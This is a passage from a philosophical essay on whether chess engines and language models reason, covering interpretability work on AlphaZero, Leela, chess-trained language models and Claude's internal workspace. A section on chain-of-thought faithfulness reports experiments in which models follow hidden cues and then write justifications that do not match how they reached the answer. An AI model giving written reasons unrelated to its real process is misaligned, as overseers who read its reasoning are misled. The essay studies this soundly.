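People also make mistakes about blocked positions. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai was losing to Arshak Petrosian and offered him his queen. According to Zahavy and colleagues, Petrosian, a grandmaster, could have won by declining it. He took the queen, which let Hazai close the position. Like Deep Thought, Petrosian captured a valuable piece without seeing how the capture would affect the pawns, but nobody would conclude that he had not been reasoning.

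Friedel's article includes another example from the grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who worked with the Deep Blue team. In 2006 he composed a fortress that he believed White could hold, but he later found a move for Black that breaks it. Illescas also suggested that a computer could recognise a fortress by checking whether several of the best moves have exactly the same score and whether that score stays stable. Readers answered with a 1981 position by Paul Lamford that looks like a fortress, although White can win it. One of them said that a person would probably call both Lamford's position and Illescas's corrected study draws, while a computer would evaluate both as wins, so each would be right half the time. A person can therefore be wrong even when they feel they have seen that a wall will hold.

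Penrose can reply that a person can come to understand a mistake. Once someone had explained the trap to Petrosian, he could have recognised it in a different position, whereas Deep Thought would have taken the rook again. This is better evidence that Deep Thought lacked understanding than the mistake itself. On this view, understanding is the ability to learn from an explanation or an example and apply the lesson elsewhere. Deep Thought lacked that ability, and the retrained AlphaZero had it only to a small extent. But people who have it can still misjudge a position, and a program does not need it to turn down a capture because of what would follow. So even if Deep Thought did not understand the wall, it may still have reasoned about the rook, though badly.

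## Chess networks that learn their own representations

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program had no rule about getting the queen out early, and no symbol with that meaning. The habit came from how its other rules interacted.

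Shannon's formula shows how this can happen. It gives 0.1 points for each legal move. After both sides have advanced the pawn in front of the king two squares, White's queen has four moves from its starting square. On h5, at the edge of the board, it would have 13, which adds 0.9 points, or nearly the value of a pawn. Moving the king's knight to its usual square gives the knight two more moves but takes three from the queen. A program that used this formula and looked only a little way ahead would tend to bring its queen out, although Shannon never wrote a rule about it.

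Dennett calls regularities like this "real patterns" because anyone who notices them can predict what the program will do. If such patterns are enough for having goals and beliefs, a reasoner does not have to store its goals and rules explicitly. Carroll's regress is also a reason to think that no thinker can store all its rules as premises. But patterns in a system's choices are not enough for reasoning, since the endgame database's moves also follow patterns.

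A reasoner may not need a stored rule that losing a queen is bad, but it presumably needs some internal state that stands for the pawn that could take the queen. We can find that state in a hand-written program by reading the code. Nobody writes the internal states of a network that learns from games, so researchers have to find out whether it has one that stands for the pawn.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

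In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and a score for each finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They gave it no piece values or opening book.

AlphaZero uses a neural network to turn a chess position into two outputs. The network processes the position through a series of layers, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The first output is a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. The second is a number v between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

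To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a tree search that uses both of the network's outputs. Each pass through the tree favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good estimates so far, or that earlier passes have rarely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result, and the program averages that estimate into the scores of the moves that led there. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run in which the program made 800 passes before each move. For most of each game, it then played the move it had visited most often.

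Suppose White's queen can take a knight defended by a pawn, and the network initially favours the capture. Some of the passes that follow this move reach positions where the pawn has taken the queen. If the network has learned that such positions usually lose, its estimates lower the capture's average value, and later passes explore a quiet move instead. AlphaZero's search rejects the capture because of the recapture, as Shannon's program does, but its programmers did not give it a value for the queen.

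Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, π(a) is the probability the search gave that move, based on its visits, and θ is the weights. The squared difference penalises bad predictions. For example, if the estimate was +0.5 in a game that White lost, it is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25. The sum moves the network's first guesses closer to the search's probabilities, and the last term keeps the weights small. If the search gave the quiet move 90% of its visits, training makes that move more likely as a first guess. In later games the network may give the capture a low probability before any search begins.

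AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network focused the search on the more promising moves.

People still supplied the rules, the score for each result, the board encoding, the search procedure, the structure of the network and the formula for training it. In the run that McGrath and colleagues describe, they also decided when the program should resign most of its games. People therefore designed AlphaZero's goal and search, but it learned its own principles for evaluating positions. Its designers never decided that losing a queen is usually bad, which makes it harder to say that they did the reasoning in advance.

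### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal activity. For example, they might train one on the activity from thousands of positions, each labelled by whether it contains a threat of mate, and then test it on new positions.

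Each layer of this network produced 16,384 numbers. The probes could only multiply these numbers by weights and add them up, and the researchers pushed most of the weights to zero. This made it unlikely that a probe was computing the chess concepts itself. The researchers tested for concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and for 116 others, such as forks and pins.

Many of the probes worked well. After ten layers of the trained network, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, a probe could hardly predict the score. Probes for mate threats became more accurate from layer to layer, which McGrath and colleagues take as evidence that the network computes what the opponent could do next. They also found that material predicted AlphaZero's estimates early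 in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

In 12 positions, the probe mistakenly predicted a score much better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will complete it, but AlphaZero's network often has to evaluate such positions itself. The probe had apparently detected the network's response to the possible capture.

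But a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. The position already determines whether there is a mate threat, so the network can only make this easier to extract, and the result may have no effect on the move. Similarly, the warmth of a computer's case indicates how hard the computer is working, but the computer does not use that warmth to calculate. A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies a mate threat instead of the threat itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that their method measures only correlation.

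Even so, their results matter to the dispute about derived meaning. In Shannon's program, 5 stands for a queen because Shannon chose it. Nobody chose which activity in AlphaZero would stand for a mate threat, so researchers had to find it and could have been wrong. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not already have. They checked that another AI system could learn these concepts, then had four top grandmasters study puzzles based on them.

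A critic can reply that tree rings also carry information about a tree's age without anyone interpreting them, but do not represent its age, because they cannot be wrong. However, if some internal activity had led AlphaZero's network to respond to nonexistent threats during training, the network would have played worse moves, and training would have tended to correct this. The network's states can therefore be wrong by a standard that does not depend on anyone interpreting them, although it does depend on the scores that people gave to winning and losing.

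### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by altering that representation and seeing whether the network's choice changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. They studied only its network, which turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers. Without search, the network reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Unlike language models trained on game records, it receives the current position directly. It also has separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine or alter the activity for one square at a time.

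Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. The network receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

A probe could predict White's second move in these puzzles with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the probe alone can't explain the higher figure.

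The researchers then made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on the changed position and copied its activity at one square into the run on the original. When they did this in one of the middle layers at the square of White's second move, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activity at the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

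They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. The effect was generally much larger than that of removing the component's other 4,095 numbers together.

This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, perhaps because that reply was usually obvious. The missing effect matters here because the reason not to take a defended knight is what the opponent could do in reply.

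*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to White's third and fourth moves, although the evidence for the fourth was weak. Cruz also examined 609 positions in which the network had no clear preference between two good moves. Disrupting the activity for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so it seems to consider more than one possible line.

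Other results from Cruz suggest that the network uses a collection of specialised methods instead of one general search. One component mattered most in puzzles that ended in mate, another mattered more in those that did not, and for some kinds of puzzle no single component made much difference. But the same component often handled White's second, third and fourth moves when the squares followed a similar pattern, which would be surprising if the network had just memorised separate answers. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

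But a system that uses patterns can still choose a move because of what the opponent could do. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of this from a newer Leela network. The paper breaks the network's activity down into features, many of which respond to something recognisable on the board. For example, one feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank.

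In one position, White can give mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A black knight on g7 blocks a black rook on f7 from defending the pawn. Lin and colleagues kept the board the same but copied the rook feature's activity from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The network's probability of taking the pawn with the queen fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

This closely resembles the earlier example of a queen that should not take a defended knight. In both cases, a possible recapture counts against a capture, and we can explain the choice without mentioning experience. However, a detailed case study of one position is limited evidence, and people still have to interpret the features. The researchers' description of the rook feature was correct in 99.3% of the cases they checked, but their descriptions of several more complex tactical features were correct only about 65% to 75% of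 the time.

### Finding a move and not playing it

The same position also shows how badly such a network can combine what it represents. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn on g2 that had nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the problem to the network giving too much weight to defence.

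In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the same kind of failure in thousands of puzzles. They worked out which move the Leela network would output if it stopped after each layer. Often a middle layer favoured the winning move, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. They repeated Jenner's experiments on 8,648 of these puzzles. The network still represented the later moves, and these representations still affected the probability it gave to the correct move.

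Sandmann and colleagues then altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. This supports their view that a learned preference for safety had overridden the solution. However, winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so giving less weight to threats should help the network solve more puzzles anyway. On a separate set, the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

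A player may see a mate and still make a safe move out of habit, so the mate was not his reason for the move. Similarly, this network seems able to represent what would follow from a move but give it too little influence on its choice. Even good evidence that the network looks ahead therefore does not show that it reasons its way to every move. We have to ask whether it reasoned in each particular case, as we did with programs that search in some positions and look up the answer in others.

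### Strong play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to play chess without explicit search. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. The networks learned to predict the resulting 15 billion scores. The largest had 270 million weights and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level.

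*Stop Regressing* (2024) describes this method as distilling Stockfish into a network. The largest network did better on chess puzzles than AlphaZero did without search. When the scores were represented differently in training, a network of this kind matched AlphaZero using 400 passes of search.

The network resembles an endgame database in that it uses the results of searches Stockfish did beforehand. But it cannot just be a table of those results, because it learned from about 55 scores for every weight it has, so it had to compress them, and it also plays well in positions it has never encountered. It is more like van Emden and Vellino's program, which replaced table entries with rules about the features of a position.

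Some of those rules might be shortcuts. For example, a network might have learned not to move its queen to a square that an enemy pawn attacks. It would then refuse to capture a knight defended by a pawn, without working out what happens after the capture. One could test this with a position in which the pawn attacks the square but cannot legally capture, because moving it would expose its own king to check. A network relying on the shortcut would still refuse the knight, whereas one that represented the opponent's possible replies could take it. A network that took the knight might still have learned a separate rule for such pawns, so the test would need many unfamiliar variations.

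*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports similar tests on a network trained to imitate moves. The network kept to the rules even in positions very unlike those in its training, so it had not just memorised which moves were legal in particular positions. It adapted its strategy less well to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns instead of the usual pieces. Programs with explicit search adapted better, as we would expect if the network relied partly on shortcuts suited to ordinary chess. Against people on Lichess, though, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess, and people presumably rely on familiar patterns too.

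*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network that plays without search. In one example, the network finds the only move to reach a fortress, the kind of blocked position that troubled the programs in Penrose's puzzles. It also scores the position as a draw. A single success like this is weaker evidence, because the network could have recognised a familiar arrangement of pieces.

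Intervention is a better test, because a table has no internal state representing the recapture that one could change without changing the board. If changing such a state in the network Ruoss and colleagues trained made it take the defended knight, the network would be closer to Shannon's program than to a database. Jenner and colleagues note that this network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead, but its high rating does not show whether it has.

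### Whether self-play gives a program its own goal

These programs also respond differently to a change of goal. If the player who got checkmated won, the network trained on Stockfish's scores would need new scores and new training, much as an endgame database would need a new table. AlphaZero would do somewhat better if someone reversed the scores for finished games, because its search could find a way to force its own checkmate within a few moves. But in most positions its network would mislead the search. Reversing the network's estimates would not solve this, because it learned them from games in which both players were trying to win ordinary chess.

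AlphaZero's goal still has some influence when it chooses a move, but much of that influence comes through what it learned earlier. Dretske requires that learning put a system's internal states in control of its behaviour. AlphaZero's responses to threats plausibly meet this condition, since they became influential by helping it to predict results and choose better moves. But AlphaZero did not learn to value winning, because its designers built that into the scores.

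Rejecting AlphaZero because it did not learn its most basic goal would be too strict, since the same test would imply that a rat has no goals of its own. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, but it does not have to learn to find food rewarding. AlphaZero qualifies if a system only has to learn what serves its basic goal.

Butlin's version of the requirement also favours AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's moves affected the later positions and results from which it learned. The network trained on Stockfish's scores only learned to give a better answer for each position separately. Leela's network is harder to classify, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier model, so the moves whose consequences it learned from were not its own. The earlier difficulty for Butlin's view, about machines that choose alike but differ in their training,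 could therefore arise for a real network.

Leela learned its excessive caution without any designer asking for it. Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the puzzles and found that it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on those positions would have discouraged the safer choice. In that sense, the caution belongs to the network more than the goal of winning does. But safety was probably not a goal. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the result was better after the correct move than after the one it chose. The caution looks more like the early queen moves in Dennett's example, a tendency that helps us predict the program's play but isn't something the program is trying to achieve.

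## Language models that reason in words

Leela's network outputs only move probabilities, so researchers have to look inside it to find out why it rejects a capture. A language model can write a reason, such as that a pawn would then take the queen. It can also discuss the weather or a tax return, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Both abilities make it look more like a human reasoner. But it learns to write by predicting text, so it might produce the words people use to give reasons without having any reasons.

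### A model that has only read chess games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million Lichess games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character, without being given a board, the rules or the aim of winning. The larger model had 50 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games it played, every one had diverged from the training games by the tenth turn, so it had not just memorised games.

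A probe of the model's internal activity could identify what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen subtracted the activity that represented a piece the model was about to move, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. Before the edit, the illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also made the model's representation of some other pieces less distinct, but it clearly changed the moves in the expected way.

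This is good evidence that a system can learn to represent a chessboard just by reading about games, but weaker evidence that it has the goal of winning. Karvonen found that the model also estimated how good the players were. In games that began with 20 random moves, it beat Stockfish's weakest setting only 16.7% of the time, but its win rate rose to 43.2% when he added the activity associated with strong players. He suggests that after random moves the model may have been predicting what weak players would do.

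Shannon's program doesn't take the defended knight because losing its queen would lower its score. Karvonen's model might give the capture a low probability because good players rarely make it, and a higher one if the earlier moves looked like a beginner's. It would then be using the recapture to predict what a player will do, not as a reason to avoid the move. In that respect, the model is more like a commentator guessing the next move than a player choosing one. Commentators reason too, but to say the same of the model, we would have to show that it works out the recapture and hasn't only learned that people avoid such captures.

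### Writing out the steps

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers turn a text predictor into a "reasoning model", which writes out steps before it answers. They first train it on worked solutions written by people. They then use reinforcement learning to reward solutions that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check.

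A language model asked about the knight might write that the queen can take it, that the pawn then takes the queen, and that White has lost a queen for a knight. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use its earlier text as a person uses notes. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that these models can solve a wider class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they answer immediately.

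They conclude that these models reason, although they call the reasoning "simulated" and deny that the models understand their own output. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information using one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be purely behavioural. People also learn to reason partly by imitating others, and often use methods they don't fully understand. For example, a pupil can do long division without knowing why it works.

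Kempt and Lavie's definition is weak in that it defines reasoning by what it achieves. An endgame database also solves problems, but only by looking up the answers. They could say that the database has no intellectual capacity of its own, but then their definition isn't purely behavioural, and they need to say what kind of process counts as reasoning. Their better argument is that a model can test and correct its own earlier steps, which a database can't do. That argument works only if the written steps affect the answer.

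### Whether statistical prediction rules out reasoning

By contrast, Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds that researchers usually define reasoning as something like thinking in a logical and systematic way, and argues that this doesn't describe what language models do. He describes a model as a function, κ(y | x), that gives the probability of each possible continuation y after a text x. The function depends only on the current text, up to some maximum length. That text includes the model's earlier steps, so they can still affect the continuation.

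Suppose a model is to follow the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Højer says that it must satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for every set of premises x and conclusion y that the rule connects, where δ is a small allowance for error. The model should also make nearly the same predictions if someone rewords the premises without changing their logic. Training doesn't enforce either condition, since it rewards the model for matching the data. Højer concludes that language models reproduce regularities in their data and do not genuinely reason. He would rather say that they make inferences in the statistician's sense, which is close to prediction.

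Højer is right that this kind of training doesn't guarantee logical consistency. But people are often inconsistent too, so reasoning can't require a guarantee. A bigger problem is that Højer's function only describes which outputs follow which inputs. An endgame program that looks up its moves can have the same function as one that searches, so describing a language model this way can't show that it doesn't reason. Højer needs evidence about how the model gets from input to output.

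The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model can't have some mental capacity because it only predicts the next word or carries out linear algebra. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) try to avoid this fallacy by asking what can change the way a model moves from one thought to another.

### Association and frozen weights

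Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think, because thinking requires rationality and the models aren't rational. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. This holds if inference requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, because a person can take bad premises to support a conclusion. It also holds if inference follows built-in rules, because a rule can be bad.

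They reach the same conclusion using Buckner's account, which treats inference as judging that a new situation resembles earlier ones. His example is a group of lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in sandy riverbeds. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand may get kicked, but she has still made an inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues then argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their test builds on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that evidence doesn't change an association. An association changes only when one item keeps occurring without the other (extinction) or takes on an opposite value, such as pleasant instead of unpleasant (counterconditioning).

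They say that training changes a language model in the same two ways, and that neither gives the model a reason to change. If a model has learned to predict "furiously" after "sleep", it will stop doing so after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". If people give low ratings to its rude replies, it will learn to stop being rude.

Models seem to work differently in conversation. If a model is shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can answer that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association, but they deny that it shows a response to reasons. They argue that a thinker can act on a reason only by believing it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and that its weights don't change during a conversation.

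This is the weakest step in their argument. A chess player who notices that a pawn defends a knight needs to remember this only until she moves. The weights of Karvonen's model were also fixed while it played, but its internal board changed with every move, and editing that board changed what it played. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, so it is unclear why only a lasting belief could give a model a reason. A man who can't form new long-term memories can still draw a conclusion from what someone has just told him, even if he will have forgotten it by tomorrow. So it would not be enough for them to reply that a conversation doesn't change how the model thinks because it will go back to its old habits in the next one.

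Even if models only associate, Buckner could still say that they infer, because he regards inference as a refined kind of association. These three papers disagree about whether language models reason, but none bases its argument on whether the models are conscious. Gottlieb and colleagues explicitly assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

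A model's written steps are faithful if they match the process that led to its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments on faithfulness. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions containing superficial cues that pointed towards a particular answer. The models could follow these cues and then write steps that justified the answer in some other way. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues interrupted models partway through their written steps or inserted mistakes, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer.

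According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an experiment found that three later reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the experiment used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time, such as saying yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these tests too, but not entirely.

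These experiments can be hard to interpret. If a model gets the right answer after someone inserts a mistake into its written steps, it may not have used the steps, or it may have corrected the mistake. Written steps can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. Højer cites evidence that even nonsensical steps can improve performance on some tasks. Kempt and Lavie describe a similar result in which meaningless filler worked as well as written steps, and the model failed when it had neither. The filler presumably helped by allowing the model to do more computation.

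People also misreport their reasons. In a 2005 experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention this experiment and compare such mistakes with a language model's account of how it added two numbers, which had little to do with how it got the result. The fact that people sometimes invent their reasons doesn't show that they never reason, and the same is true of language models.

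But a model's written steps may be how it works out its answer, or only an explanation of that answer. Similarly, a shopper may add up prices on paper, or add them in her head and explain afterwards how she did it. If someone secretly changes a figure on the paper, she will get a different total, whereas an error in her later explanation won't affect the total she reached in her head. Unfaithful steps are like that faulty explanation. Any reasoning the model did happened outside the text, so Kempt and Lavie can't point to the text as the reasoning.

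Researchers could test whether a model's stated reason for leaving the knight alone affects its choice by changing that reason. Suppose the model has written that the pawn can take the queen, and we replace this with a claim that the pawn is pinned and can't move. If the model now takes the knight, the written reason affected its choice. If it still leaves the knight alone, it may have checked the claim against the position, or it may just tend to avoid such captures. To find out which, researchers would have to look inside the model, as they did with Leela.

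### A workspace inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for silent reasoning in Claude, a family of language models made by their employer, Anthropic. They drew on global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can use. For example, a plan to go shopping enters the workspace, while the information that someone uses to keep their balance normally stays outside it.

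The researchers first identified what the model was in a position to say, whether or not it was about to say it. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activity in that layer at position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts picks out activity that tends to make the model more likely to use a particular word across contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

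When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contained "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

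The J-space typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in the model's representation of a middle step. But swapping just this part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping everything else. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response to that second swap.

Ludwig and Munroe objected that the visual system has no concepts because it can't use its supposed knowledge of multiplication for anything but vision. The J-space does better on this test. Replacing "France" with "China" in it could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. However, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers made them twice as strong. They worked best for countries and badly for number words.

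Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When the model continued a passage whose lines were about equal in length, it broke its own lines in roughly the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

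When the most active parts of the J-space were removed, the model could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. The removal reduced its performance on mathematics problems less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think that written steps do some of the work the J-space would otherwise do. If they are right, this supports Kempt and Lavie's view that the steps can be part of the reasoning.

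The method mainly finds concepts that the model can express as a single word or part of a word, and it lists them without showing how the model combines them. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the model represents the claim that spiders have eight legs. This matters for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, on which an inference depends on how the parts of a representation fit together. Another limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on another model.

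### Access without experience

These results bear directly on access consciousness, because the J-space holds information that the model can report, reason with and use to control what it writes. They don't show whether there is anything it is like to be the model, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. Butlin and three co-authors call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that research into the workings of language models has produced. But they remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, which they regard as distinct from access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, think that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace. On their view, a full explanation of access would leave no further question about experience.

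The model's descriptions of its own experience are little help in deciding whether it has any. Removing part of the J-space made these descriptions less vivid and more mechanical, but it had the same effect when the model described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether or not the model has any.

Perhaps reasoning requires access but not experience. Block's definition already ties access to reasoning, but the experiments suggest a more substantial requirement, that a fact might have to be available for many purposes before a thinker can reason from it. The woman who concludes that the streets are wet meets this requirement, since she could also use the fact that it rained to decide whether to water the garden. Shannon's program doesn't meet it, because it uses the score of −6 only to choose a move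 and couldn't use the recapture to warn a friend about the same trap. In this respect, the program's use of the recapture is more like the language model's use of line length than like the model's use of "spider".

This requirement would exclude the chess program without assuming that reasoners must have experiences. But suppose an engineer adds a second program that can read Shannon's search tree and answer questions about it. The combined system can now report the recapture as well as use it to choose a move, but the original program still rejects the capture through exactly the same steps. It is hard to see why the addition would turn those steps into reasoning. A reasoner that can use a fact for many purposes is more flexible, but that flexibility doesn't seem necessary for the fact to be a reason for one particular choice.

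Language models don't provide a clear case of reasoning without experience either. Few people think that Shannon's chess program has experiences, so if it reasons, reasoning without experience is possible. It is easier to argue that a language model reasons if it has something like a workspace, but that workspace also makes it harder to assume that the model isn't conscious.

### Whether language models raise the standard

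Language models don't give us new grounds to deny that a chess program reasons. Someone could argue that they do, because a language model can explain why it left the knight alone and apply the same idea to a business deal. Beside that, it may seem generous to say that a program reasons because it compares two numbers. But Jack still made an inference when he worked out from Jill's bicycle where she was hiding, even if an adult could explain it better. Comparing the chess program with a language model shows what the chess program can't do, but we already knew that it couldn't explain its moves or talk about anything else.

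It is more plausible that reasoning comes in degrees, and that a system can be closer to a human reasoner in one way and further away in another. A language model can draw on far more subjects than Shannon's program, and it can state reasons, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with its choice. When Shannon's program rejects a capture, anyone can trace the decision to the recapture. Karvonen's model represents the board but may not choose moves in order to win, whereas Shannon's program was built to win but can represent only chess. If Shannon's program reasons, it does so about very little, but a language model that gives a better explanation of a move hasn't necessarily reasoned better about it.
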